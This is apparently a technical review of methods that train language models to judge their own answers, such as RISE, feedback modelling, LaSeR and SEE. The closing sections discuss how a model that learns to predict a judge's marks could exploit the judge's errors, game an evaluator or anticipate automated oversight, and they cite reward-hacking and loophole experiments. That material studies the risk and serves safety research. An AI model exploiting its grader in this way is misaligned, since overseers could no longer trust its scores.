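| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

The asymmetry is clear in the smallest model and much weaker in the largest. At 7 billion parameters, answer training improved the verdicts by 4.4 points and checking-only training by 5.0. The scores also depend on how many of the solutions were right, so a model could gain several points just by giving the more common verdict more often.

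The asymmetry is stronger when models judge their own answers. In *Trust, But Verify*, training the 7B base model only on solving problems raised its accuracy from 17.5 to 41.7 percent, but the share of its verdicts that were correct fell from 50.5 to 46.6 percent. Approving every answer would have made 41.7 percent of the verdicts correct, so the trained model was probably approving most of its answers.

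The recomputation argument offers a simple explanation for the asymmetry. Checking a result often involves solving the problem, but a model that has only learned to solve problems has had no practice in rejecting its own results.

### Mixing, checking first and alternating

If checking and answering teach different things, training on both might work better than either alone. Chen and colleagues compared three schedules, each with 1,000 steps in total:

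- **Mixed:** every step trains the model on both tasks. This follows *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, an earlier method.
- **Checking first:** the model spends 400 steps on checking and then 600 on answering.
- **Alternating:** after a fixed number of answering steps, the model goes through a checking phase that uses the answers it has just written. The cycle then repeats.

| Training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
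|---|---|---|---|
| Answering only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Checking only | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Mixed | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| Checking first | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Alternating | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

Alternating is the only combination that beats answering alone at every size, by 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points, even though some of its 1,000 steps go to checking rather than answering. But the leads are again about as large as the uncertainty in the averages, and at 3 billion parameters checking alone does just as well.

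Part of the gain from alternating also comes from MATH500, where the answering-only baseline had probably lost accuracy. The two larger models trained by alternating scored 64.5 and 72.9, better than with answering alone but a little below the 65.9 and 75.5 that Alibaba reported for the starting models.

Mixing raised the smallest model's average accuracy by 0.9 points, made no difference to the middle one's and lowered the largest one's by 1.7. The drop at 7 billion parameters comes mainly from AMC23, where accuracy fell from 65.3 to 59.2, and AIME25, where it fell from 18.1 to 9.8. These two contests have 70 problems in total, so the average may exaggerate the damage. On MATH500 and OlympiadBench, the mixed model scored 2.6 and 2.7 points higher than the answering-only model.

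In Chen and colleagues' 7B results, the model trained on both tasks in the same step scores closer to the checking-only model than to the answering-only model on five of the six benchmarks. On AMC23, for example, it scored 59.2, compared with 59.7 for checking only and 65.3 for answering only. This doesn't fit well with their argument that answering dominates when a single step includes both tasks, because the mixed model should then resemble the answering-only one. The two tasks may instead require conflicting changes to the same weights, as in the one-weight model with b = −1, and training on them in separate phases may reduce the conflict.

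The mixed method did better in its original setting. *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* reports that it improved the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Those models started with more mathematical or reasoning training, so the drop at 7 billion parameters may be specific to Chen and colleagues' setup.

### RISE, which trains both tasks in every step

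RISE also mixes solving and checking within each step. Researchers at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, used PPO rather than GRPO to train Qwen2.5 base models on 8,523 of the harder problems from MATH.

At each step, the model solves a batch of problems. The verifier scores a solution 1 if its final result is right and in the required box, −0.5 if it is in the box but wrong, and −1 if there is no box. Some of the problems and solutions then go into new prompts that explain these rules and ask the model to criticise each solution and predict its score. The prediction earns its own reward when it matches the score exactly. Both kinds of output go into the same update. By default, there is one checking prompt for every eight solving prompts.

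Solving-only training used the same settings, and nearly all of RISE's average gain of 0.4 to 1.2 points over it comes from one contest:

| Change from solving-only training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC23 | +1.6 | +5.0 | +4.6 |
| Average of the other four benchmarks | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.3 |

AMC23 has 40 problems, so five points is two problems. On the other four benchmarks in the average, including the much larger MATH500, learning to check made practically no difference.

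The verdicts improved far more, from 26.8 to 74.5 percent correct at the smallest size and from 46.6 to 69.2 percent at the largest. As with the results of Pan and colleagues, some of this gain could come from rejecting most answers. The smallest model got 24.4 percent of its answers right, so always predicting "wrong" would have been correct about 75.6 percent of the time, slightly more often than the trained model was. The 7B model beat that strategy by about 12 points, which is clearer evidence of skill.

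*Trust, But Verify* includes two further experiments that test whether better checking leads to better solving. In the first, the researchers varied the number of checking prompts from none to as many as there were solving prompts. Verdicts kept improving as the number grew, but solving accuracy rose, fell slightly and rose again, which would be unexpected if each improvement in checking carried over to solving.

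The second experiment compared online checking, in which the model judges the answers it is currently writing, with the same amount of *offline* checking, in which it judges a fixed set of answers from the finished solving-only model. The offline models were much worse at judging their own answers but solved problems about as well as the online ones. Any small benefit checking had for solving therefore did not depend on the model becoming good at judging itself.

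Training a model to evaluate its answers may help it check its work more effectively while it solves a problem. Among solutions that contained words such as "verify" or "recheck", those from RISE models were right 1.7 to 6.5 percentage points more often than those from models trained only to solve problems. But the models may have used these words on different problems. If RISE models used them more often on easy problems, their accuracy on these solutions would be higher even if the checks achieved nothing.

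### Evidence from other groups

Later work offers little independent confirmation of the results in *Trust, But Verify*. Pan and colleagues compare their method with RISE, but they copied the scores for RISE and for solving-only training from that paper.

Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes using a similar idea in a much larger model, with 560 billion parameters. When the model's answers stop improving, training switches to a phase in which the model judges its own outputs, with an emphasis on difficult cases. Meituan reports that this made training converge faster and improved the answers, but does not compare scores with and without this phase. Several members of Chen's team also work at Meituan, so this is not an independent test.

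A study at Google suggests how much these methods depend on the verifier's labels. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) had models judge their own solutions to logic puzzles, without reference solutions, and then trained them to prefer the solutions they had approved. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 improved from 31.0 percent to between 40.7 and 44.8 percent, depending on the procedure, while training with correct labels brought it to 53.3 percent. A 1-billion-parameter model barely improved, from 7.8 to 8.4 percent. A 12-billion-parameter model did nearly as well with its own verdicts as with correct labels (52.8 compared with 53.6 percent), but only when it also revised its solutions over several rounds of feedback.

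## Predicting a critic's written feedback

A verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" carries at most one bit of information about an answer. A written critique can also locate the mistake and explain how to fix it. Song and colleagues trained a model to predict the critique that a stronger model would write about its answer, a method they call feedback modelling. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 writes the answers, and Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 critiques them. Training changes only the Llama model. At inference, it answers without a critic and without writing a critique.

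### One training step

Each step uses 32 questions and has five parts:

1. The Llama model answers every question eight times.
2. The critic writes a critique of each answer in under 200 words and ends by stating whether the answer was correct. Its prompt contains the question and the answer but no reference solution.
3. The Llama model reads the critique and tries again.
4. GRPO updates the model on the rewards for both attempts.
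5. In a separate prompt, the Llama model sees the question and its first answer. The training program applies the next-token loss to the critique that the critic actually wrote.

Suppose the model writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 58, so the answer is 398. The critic might reply, "17 × 4 is 68, not 58. Your previous attempt was incorrect." Part 5 makes this reply more probable after the question and the wrong answer.

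If x is the prompt, y the answer, c the critique and h the number of the attempt, the added loss is

$$\ell_{\text{FM}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} -\ln p_\pi(c_h \mid x_h, y_h)\Big]$$

In the experiments, the sum has only one term, for the critique of the first answer. The full objective is

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) - \lambda\, \ell_{\text{FM}}(\pi)$$

where J is the expected reward over both attempts and λ is 0.2. Unlike Post-Completion Learning, the method has no reward for a correct verdict. The model learns to evaluate only by imitating the critic, but the answers it learns to evaluate are its own current ones.

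### Why the added loss treats the answer as fixed

As with the consistency reward in Post-Completion Learning, the model could do well on the added loss by giving answers that are easy to evaluate. Let ℓ(y) be the loss on the critique of answer y. The full gradient of the expected loss has two terms:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y}[\ell(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y}[\nabla \ell(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y}[\ell(y)\, \nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x)]$$

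The first term improves the model's predictions of the critiques for answers it has given. The second changes which answers the model gives, and minimising the loss would make answers with unpredictable critiques less likely.

For example, a critique of a serious attempt might have 30 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, for a total loss of about 20.8. If the model left the answer blank, the critic might write "There is no answer" every time, and the loss would soon be close to zero. The second term would therefore push the model towards blank answers. Song and colleagues leave this term out by treating the sampled answer as a constant. The loss can still change later answers through attention and the shared weights.

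### Learning from failed attempts

Song and colleagues argue that critiques are especially useful when the model rarely succeeds. Suppose a fraction ε of rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The simplest form of reinforcement learning estimates each component of the gradient by averaging R·g over the rollouts, where R is the reward and g is that component of the gradient of ln π(y | x).

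In the easiest case, g equals 1 in every successful rollout. Each term in the average is then 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. After N rollouts, the standard error as a fraction of the true value is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon N}}$$

Reducing this to one half takes N = 4(1 − ε)/ε rollouts, which is 4 when half of the rollouts succeed and 396 when one in a hundred does. Song and colleagues prove that the number of rollouts needed grows at least in proportion to 1/ε for every component of the gradient.

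At a success rate of 1 percent, all eight answers in a GRPO group fail 92 percent of the time, and the group then provides no training signal for GRPO. The critic's eight critiques still contribute to the added loss.

The theory also covers a limit that more rollouts would not remove. Successful answers may contain very little information about some of the ways the model's internal representation could change. Predicting critiques can change the representation in those ways too.

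The proofs rely on strong simplifying assumptions. The model makes one attempt per question, and its probabilities depend on a linear function of the representation. All rollouts come from the starting model, even after training has changed the weights. The feedback gradient is also evaluated at the starting weights, and critiques must vary in the directions where rewards provide little information.

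Under these assumptions, Song and colleagues prove that feedback modelling changes the representation, but not that it raises the reward. Critiques unrelated to the answer could meet the same assumptions if they varied enough, so whether the change helps has to be tested by experiment.

### Accuracy of the first answer

The closest comparison is a model trained with GRPO on both attempts, without the added loss. That model also reads the critiques before its second attempt but isn't trained to predict them. The table gives the percentage of correct first answers, except in the two writing tests, which a judge scores from 1 to 10.

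| Test | Starting model | GRPO on both attempts | With feedback modelling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 35.2 | 88.0 | +52.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.4 | 90.5 | +52.1 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 95.0 | 97.8 | +2.8 |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 37.6 | 52.3 | 56.7 | +4.4 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6 | 57.8 | 63.6 | +5.8 |
| AIME24, trained on DAPO | 2.5 | 2.5 | 8.3 | +5.8 |
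| AIME24, trained on DeepMath | 2.5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | +0.8 |
| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.41 | 8.40 | +1.99 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 6.29 | 6.39 | +0.10 |

In Knights and Knaves, the model has to work out which of five characters always tell the truth and which always lie. In Shortest Path, it has to find a route through a grid with obstacles. In Binary Matrix, it has to find the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero.

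The gains on the first two puzzles are far larger than chance would produce. Each puzzle has 200 test problems, so the standard error of these differences is about four points. The gain on Binary Matrix could be due to chance. Either gain on MATH500 could be too, taken by itself, though the model improved with both training sets. The 5.8-point difference on AIME24 amounts to fewer than two problems.

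Feedback modelling helped a lot on Shortest Path and Knights and Knaves but little elsewhere, because on those two puzzles ordinary GRPO had taught the model to use critiques but not to do well without them. On Shortest Path, 38.4 percent of its first answers were right, compared with 83.6 percent after it read the critique and tried again. On Knights and Knaves, the figures were 35.2 and 63.6 percent.

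Song and colleagues also saw GRPO get stuck on Shortest Path when the model had only one attempt. The model learned to answer "infeasible", meaning that no route exists, for every grid. GRPO can't correct this habit because identical answers earn identical rewards, but a critique can correct it by pointing out a move the model overlooked. One-attempt and two-attempt GRPO scored 38.5 and 38.4 percent. If about 38 percent of the test grids have no route, both models may have been answering "infeasible" every time.

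On Binary Matrix, allowing a second attempt was enough to raise GRPO's first-answer accuracy from 12.5 to 95.0 percent, which left little room for feedback modelling to improve it. The starting model was right least often on this puzzle, so a low starting success rate alone doesn't predict where feedback modelling will help.

Song and colleagues point out that the similarity between training and test questions also matters. The training and test puzzles came from the same generators, whereas the mathematics tests came from different collections than the training problems. The two writing tests show the difference most clearly because they used the same trained model. That model was trained on stories, and it gained almost two points on LitBench, which consists of stories, but only 0.10 on WritingBench, which includes business, legal and academic writing. It seems to have learned from the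 critiques mostly about the kind of task it was trained on.

### Error awareness or distillation

In a summary for general readers, Song and colleagues describe feedback modelling as sharpening the model's "internal error awareness". A rival explanation is *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. The critic is about 29 times as large as the Llama model and can often solve the problem itself, so the Llama model may learn solutions from the critiques, as models may have done from GPT-4.1's evaluations in Post-Completion Learning.

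Some critiques contain solutions. In one Shortest Path example, the Llama model had answered "infeasible", and the critic listed every cell on a valid route to the destination. In a mathematics example, the critic gave the correct sum, 56,841, which was also the final answer. In a Knights and Knaves example, by contrast, the critic pointed out circular reasoning and suggested using truth tables without revealing who was lying.

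The starting model's second attempts also suggest that the critiques were informative. On MATH500, its accuracy rose from 37.6 to 58.3 percent after one critique, though some of that rise may come from having another try. On Shortest Path and Binary Matrix, the critiques did not help the starting model, even though learning to predict them later helped a great deal on Shortest Path. Distillation could still explain this, because a model can learn in training from text that it can't yet use as advice.

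The second method in the same paper provides stronger evidence. In *self-distillation*, the model revises its answer using the critique and then learns to give good revised answers when it sees only the original question. It never learns to predict a critique. The first-answer scores were:

| Test | GRPO on both attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
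| Shortest Path | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| WritingBench | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Self-distillation achieved about 85 percent of feedback modelling's gain on the first two puzzles and did better on WritingBench. So a model can get most of the large gains without learning to evaluate, but it does need some way of getting the information in the critiques into its weights.

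Song and colleagues also replaced the critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then worked much less well, which is unsurprising because the model needs to know what went wrong to write a better second answer. They ran this test on self-distillation and on GRPO with two attempts, but not on feedback modelling, so it doesn't show how much a model gains from predicting verdicts alone.

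Two further runs would help distinguish between the explanations. One would train the Llama model directly on the critic's solutions to the same questions, to measure what ordinary distillation achieves. The other would use a critic no better at the task than the Llama model.

### Weston's forward prediction

Weston (2016), in *Dialog-based Language Learning*, compared bare verdicts with more informative feedback. Weston trained a small neural network to answer questions about short stories, such as where Mary was after she went to the hallway and then travelled to the kitchen. The training data contained answers of varying quality, each followed by a teacher's reply, and the network learned to predict the reply. Weston called this *forward prediction*.

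The network first scores the possible answers using only the story and the question. Extra layers then compare these scores with the answer in the training data and predict the teacher's reply. For example, if the network gives "kitchen" a probability of 0.9 and "bedroom" 0.1, but the answer in the data is "bedroom", the extra layers can predict "No". This works only if the network's own choice is correct, so training it to predict the reply also trains it to answer. Weston removed the extra layers for testing, which makes this an early case of leaving the evaluation out at inference.

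The table shows how accurately the network answered new questions after learning from three kinds of reply. The columns give the share of correct answers in its training data.

| Teacher's reply | 50% correct | 10% correct | 1% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether the answer is right | 93 | 54 | 30 |
| A hint when it is wrong, such as "they are downstairs" | 97 | 99 | 66 |
| The right answer when it is wrong | 99 | 96 | 99 |

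When nearly all the answers were wrong, the network learned almost everything from predicting corrections but little from predicting bare verdicts. The verdicts were still useful, since a network that copied only the answers marked by a separate reward reached 91 percent with the same 1 percent of correct answers. But forward prediction did not use that reward, and the network had no other signal that "yes" was better than "no".

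On a larger set of questions about films, where 1 percent of the answers were correct, forward prediction reached 24 percent accuracy with verdicts and 58 percent with corrections. These results favour the distillation explanation, since the Llama model also began with very few correct answers to the puzzles. They are only suggestive, because Weston's network chose from a list of candidate answers and learned from a fixed set instead of its own.

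Forward prediction also depended on the variety of the wrong answers. When Weston changed the half-correct data so that "bathroom" made up about half of the wrong answers, accuracy with bare verdicts fell from 93 to 68 percent. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016) later applied forward prediction to a model that learned during conversations. It grouped similar teacher replies and trained equally on each group so that common replies would not dominate, much as label balancing does for verdicts.

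### Feedback without a stronger critic

If distillation alone explained the benefit, a model should gain nothing from learning to predict explanations it had written itself. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this on software repair in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model tried to fix a program, saw the results and wrote an explanation of what had gone right or wrong. They then trained the model with the next-token loss on the explanation only. The model received no reward for its repairs and wrote no explanations when tested.

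On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the model's success rate rose from 44.2 to 49.2 percent. GRPO reached 48.0 percent after twice as many updates. The 5-point gain is only about one and a half standard errors if the two scores' errors are independent, and the lead over GRPO could easily be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that a model can improve without a stronger critic by explaining its own attempts. The explanations do, however, draw on program output and test results that the model did not have when it began the repair.

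Light and colleagues also trained the model on single problems that it had failed in all 64 initial attempts, which would give GRPO nothing to learn from. Its success rate reached 1.75 percent on one problem and 3.29 percent on another. These rates are too low to show clearly that the model had learned anything. A model with a constant success rate of 3.29 percent would have a 12 percent chance of failing 64 times in a row, and at 1.75 percent the chance would be 32 percent.

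Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, found a similarly modest effect when a model learned to predict a simulated user's replies to its drafts. The added loss raised its accuracy on mathematics from 77.8 to 79.6 percent, a gain of about one standard error of either score. After training, their model also uses the predicted replies to revise its drafts, so the gain may not come from better first drafts.

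The model in the software experiment did not need the official test result to write useful explanations. It again reached 49.2 percent when Light and colleagues withheld that result while it wrote them. It could still see the results of any tests it had run itself, so it may often have known whether the repair worked.

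## Predicting the score in one token or as a judge's marks

Written evaluations slow training because the model has to generate one for every answer it evaluates. *LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Renmin University of China and Tencent, uses no written evaluations. The model answers a mathematics problem and stops. The training program then looks up the probability the model assigns to one particular token coming next, and trains the model so that this probability reflects whether the answer is right.

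### From the verifier's reward to one probability

The derivation starts with a model that evaluates an answer y to a question x by writing a single token z, either z_c for "correct" or z_i for "incorrect". The reward r̂ is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. A penalty of strength β_v keeps the model close to the *reference model* π_ref, a fixed copy of the model from before training.

1. The policy that does best under this reward and penalty has a known form, in which Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1:

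$$\pi(z \mid x, y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, y)\, e^{\hat r / \beta_v}$$

2. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$\hat r = \beta_v \ln \frac{\pi(z \mid x, y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, y)} + \beta_v \ln Z$$

3. Only the right verdict earns a reward, so Z equals 1 + p(e^{1/β_v} − 1), where p is the reference model's probability for that verdict. If p is small enough, Z is close to 1 and the last term vanishes.

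4. The verdict z_c earns 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. That is also the verifier's reward r_v for the answer, so

$$r_v \approx \beta_v \ln \frac{\pi(z_c \mid x, y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_c \mid x, y)}$$

Yang and colleagues therefore skip reinforcement learning on verdicts and train the right-hand side to equal the left. The reference model's probability for z_c hardly varies between answers, so they replace its logarithm with a constant, c_ref. The model's score for its own answer and the loss are then

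$$r_s = \beta_v\,\big(\ln \pi_\theta(z_c \mid x, y) - c_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = (r_s - r_v)^2$$

They add this loss to GRPO with a weight of 0.1. They also weight the losses so that right and wrong answers count equally overall.

For the Qwen models, β_v is 0.1 and c_ref is −23. Suppose that after answering 408 to 17 × 24, the model gives z_c a probability of e⁻¹⁶, or about one in nine million. The score is 0.1 × (−16 + 23) = 0.7. The answer is right, so the loss is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and training raises the probability towards e⁻¹³, about one in 440,000. If the answer had been 398 with the same score, the loss would have been 0.49 and training would have lowered the probability towards e⁻²³, about one in ten billion. A score above 0.5 counts as a verdict of "correct".

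For z_c, Yang and colleagues chose a token that normally marks the start of an image and has no use in these problems. The more obvious choice, "Yes", has a reference probability of about e⁻⁹ after a finished answer. With β_v at 0.1, using "Yes" would make Z about 3.4 instead of 1 and limit the score to a maximum of 0.91.

The tiny probabilities also help keep the answers from getting worse. When Yang and colleagues instead trained the model in the usual way to predict one token after right answers and another after wrong ones, which pushes the probabilities towards 1, the reward for answers dropped markedly. Giving their own loss a larger weight also did harm. The evaluation's loss can make the answers worse, as in the one-weight model with b = −1, by an amount that depends on how far the loss has to move the model.

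The score adds no overhead to training, because the program already computes token probabilities after generation and can include one more. A deployed system must run the model for one extra step to read the score, but it can skip that step if it drops the evaluation. Yang and colleagues considered saving the step by reading the score one position earlier, but in training the model occasionally wrote the special token there and kept generating.

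### Accuracy with and without the loss

The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks for the smallest model and five for the others. In the last column, the model's score for its own answer also makes up a tenth of the answer's advantage during training.

| Starting model | GRPO | GRPO with the loss | Score also used in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker, 3B | 30.8 | 32.4 | 32.8 |
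| Qwen2.5, 7B | 41.8 | 41.1 | 42.7 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 7B | 45.0 | 45.4 | 45.5 |

The first two columns show an unusually clean test of whether learning to evaluate improves answers. The evaluation contains no text, so the model can't learn mathematics from it, and no stronger model is involved. The loss changed accuracy by +1.6, −0.7 and +0.4 points. Most of the 3B model's gain comes from MATH500, where accuracy rose by 3.1 points, not much more than one standard error.

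Using the score in the reward brought the gains to 2.0, 0.9 and 0.5 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the score makes the reward more fine-grained and compensates for mistakes by the verifier, which can misread answers in complicated formats. It may also favour shorter answers, which tended to score higher than longer answers to the same question.

The verdicts improved much more. Yang and colleagues measure them by an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. A model that gives every answer the same verdict scores zero. The F1 score rose from between 39 and 51 with GRPO to between 72 and 80 with the loss, although the GRPO models had to write out their evaluations and had not been trained to evaluate answers. The Open-Reasoner-Zero model's scores for its own answers did about as well as those of a separate judge with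 72 billion parameters (77.6 compared with 76.8).

Some of this skill is recognising hard questions. When that model had given both right and wrong answers to the same question, a right answer scored higher than a wrong one 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

The scores were less reliable outside mathematics. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on general questions, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the verifier. Right answers outscored wrong ones only 61 percent of the time on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and 58 percent on GPQA-Diamond. Using these scores in the reward made the answers worse, so the researchers left the scores out, and accuracy was about the same as with GRPO.

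### FABSVer, which writes the answer and evaluation together

Pan and colleagues kept the written evaluation but tried to train it more efficiently by having the model write it in the same output as the answer. The two smaller FABSVer models had trouble with this format, so they first trained for 20 steps on correct outputs from the largest model.

| Model size | Right answers: answers only | Right answers: FABSVer | Right verdicts: RISE | Right verdicts: FABSVer | GPU-hours: RISE | GPU-hours: FABSVer |
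|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.0 | 26.6 | 74.5 | 79.8 | 192 | 98 |
| 3 billion | 32.5 | 33.9 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 192 | 136 |
| 7 billion | 41.7 | 44.1 | 69.2 | 73.7 | 384 | 244 |

FABSVer needed 29 to 49 percent fewer GPU-hours than RISE. Writing everything in one output probably explains only a small part of this difference, because RISE's separate checking prompts add an eighth to the number of outputs by default. RISE also has to train PPO's second network.

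Part of the gain in answer accuracy comes from resetting the reference model. Pan and colleagues prove that the policy's divergence from this model, which training penalises, limits the average reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r}]$$

KL is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Suppose the reference model earns 1 on a quarter of its outputs and 0 on the rest. The last term is then ln(0.75 + 0.25e), or about 0.36, so a policy with a divergence of 0.1 can't average more than 0.46. After every four passes through the training problems, Pan and colleagues replaced the reference model with the current policy, which reset the divergence to zero and gave the policy room to improve.

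These resets added 1.0, 0.6 and 1.5 points to answer accuracy at the three sizes, more than a third of the gain in each case. The argument for resets doesn't involve evaluation, so they might help a model trained only on answers just as much, but the comparison doesn't include such a model.

The accuracy of the verdicts varies between benchmarks. On MATH500, 88.3 percent of the 7B model's verdicts were right, compared with 77.4 percent if it had accepted every answer. On Minerva, only 47.5 percent were right, compared with 64.6 percent if it had rejected every answer.

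### Predicting marks where no reference answer exists

Many requests have no single right answer to compare with, so developers often rely on a judge's marks. A model can learn to predict these marks instead of a verdict. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base to do this using Self-Evaluation Elicitation (SEE). After each answer, the model predicts five marks from 0 to 9, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, marks the answer without seeing the predictions.

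Training alternates between two phases. The first is reinforcement learning with a reward for both the quality of the answer and the accuracy of the predictions:

$$r = 0.7\,q + 0.3\left(1 - \frac{m}{9}\right)^2$$

Here q is the judge's average mark for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, divided by 9, and m is the average distance between the predicted and actual marks. Complexity and verbosity don't count towards quality, because more of them isn't always better. An output without five valid predictions gets −1.

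In one example, the untrained model wrongly called the AK-47 a "bullpup" rifle and predicted marks of 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2. The judge gave 2, 1, 8, 4 and 4. With q = 11/27 and m = 3.4, the reward would be about 0.40. The trained model described the rifle correctly and predicted 8, 8, 8, 3 and 2. The judge gave 8, 9, 9, 3 and 4, for a reward of about 0.92.

In the second phase, the training program takes up to 400 outputs from the first phase, replaces the predicted marks with the judge's, and trains the model to reproduce the judge's marks. The loss covers only the five mark tokens. Most of the judge's marks are middling, so the program samples high, middling and low marks about equally.

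SEE went through both phases 15 times using the same 160 prompts. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a model trained on about 5,000 prompts using only the first phase. On prompts from HelpSteer2, the dataset that also supplied the training prompts, the average error in a predicted mark was roughly 1.8 before training and 1.3 after SEE. The error for the model trained using only the first phase was between these two values.

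They conclude that the ability was mostly present already and that training brought it out. Before training, the five marks the model considered most likely included the judge's mark 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. But random guessing is easy to beat when most marks are middling, so a better test would compare the model with always guessing the most common marks.

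### Does the second phase leave the answers alone?

Zhang and colleagues describe the second phase as leaving the answer untouched. This is true of the loss, which covers no answer tokens, but the update can still change later answers through attention and the shared weights. The experiment included a run with only the second phase, which tests this. The table gives the quality q of the answers according to GPT-5.4:

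| Test | Starting model | First phase only | Second phase only | Both phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.644 | 0.662 | 0.642 | 0.704 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.788 | 0.789 | 0.711 | 0.792 |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | 0.568 | 0.569 | 0.472 | 0.575 |
| WildBench 2 | 0.560 | 0.561 | 0.464 | 0.567 |

With only the second phase, quality fell by 0.08 to 0.10 on three of the four tests. The drop may be smaller than it looks, because in direct comparisons on those tests the judge preferred these answers over the starting model's in 47 to 50 percent of cases. Each result also comes from a single training run. Still, restricting the loss to the mark tokens evidently doesn't guarantee that the answers stay the same. The restriction does help, since applying the loss to the whole output lowered the quality of SEE's answers by 0.03 to 0.07.

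With both phases, quality rose clearly only on HelpSteer2. Every run that used reinforcement learning rewarded accurate predictions as well as quality, so we can't tell whether learning to predict marks helped improve the answers.

### Learning the grader's errors

A model that learns to predict a judge's marks also learns where the judge is wrong. If the judge gives full marks for correctness to a confident answer with an invented source, full marks is the right prediction. The model could then use this to write answers that get better marks than they deserve. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method could help a model game an evaluator or anticipate automated oversight.

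Learning to predict a judge's errors does not train a model to exploit them unless the same judge also rewards its answers, as in SEE's first phase. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a judge can also lead to exploitation, so the objection to self-evaluation is that learning to predict the marks might make it faster or more thorough.

One reply is that developers can separate prediction from optimisation by choosing which tokens each reward affects, as Ma and colleagues did for answers and stated confidence. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a similar division, after finding that ordinary GRPO could do much worse when the reward for confidence was a logarithmic score.

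SEE separates the two tasks only in its second phase. In the first, the whole output shares one reward, so a slightly worse answer can get a higher reward if its marks are easier to predict. For example, lowering q by 0.1 reduces the reward by 0.07, but raising the squared term by 0.25 increases it by 0.075.

Separating the rewards removes this incentive but leaves two other problems. What the model learns about the judge can still affect its answers through the weights, as SEE's second phase suggests. And if the judge's marks also determine the answer's reward, the model is still rewarded for exploiting the judge's errors. Avoiding that requires a different source of reward for the answers, such as a verifier or a second judge with different weaknesses.

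### Evidence on exploitation

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 directly tests whether training a model to predict its grader makes it exploit the grader more, and the existing evidence is indirect. A direct test would train the same model with and without the predictions, using a grader with known errors, and compare the two versions' answers when the evaluation is left out.

Zhang and colleagues also scored the same answers with two other judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On HelpSteer2, SEE raised the quality score by 0.060 with GPT-5.4 as judge, but only by 0.024 and 0.036 with the other two. Some of that gain may therefore be specific to GPT-5.4, the judge used in training. On the other three tests, however, the gains were larger with the new judges (0.015 to 0.027) than with GPT-5.4 (0.004 to 0.007), the opposite of what one would expect if the model had learned to write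 answers that GPT-5.4 in particular scores highly. This comparison would not reveal errors common to all three judges, and no people rated the answers.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) is more relevant to the objection. In its experiments, visible reward hacking appeared only in models that, when probed directly, showed they had learned how their evaluator worked. This fits the idea that a model has to understand a grader before it can exploit it, but the evidence is correlational. Instruction-trained versions of the models showed more of this knowledge, though their safety training partly kept them from acting on it.

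A model can also discover a loophole without any training in prediction. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a judge's verdict was the only reward, and one judge was designed to accept every answer that was not in the required box. The policy began to exploit this at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another policy, which had no initial tendency to write unboxed answers, produced only five in 76,800 samples and never exploited the loophole.

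This suggests a limit on what self-evaluation can teach a model about its grader. If the model predicts marks only for its own answers, its training includes the grader's errors only on the kinds of answers it already writes. Training on marks for other models' answers could reveal more of the grader's loopholes.

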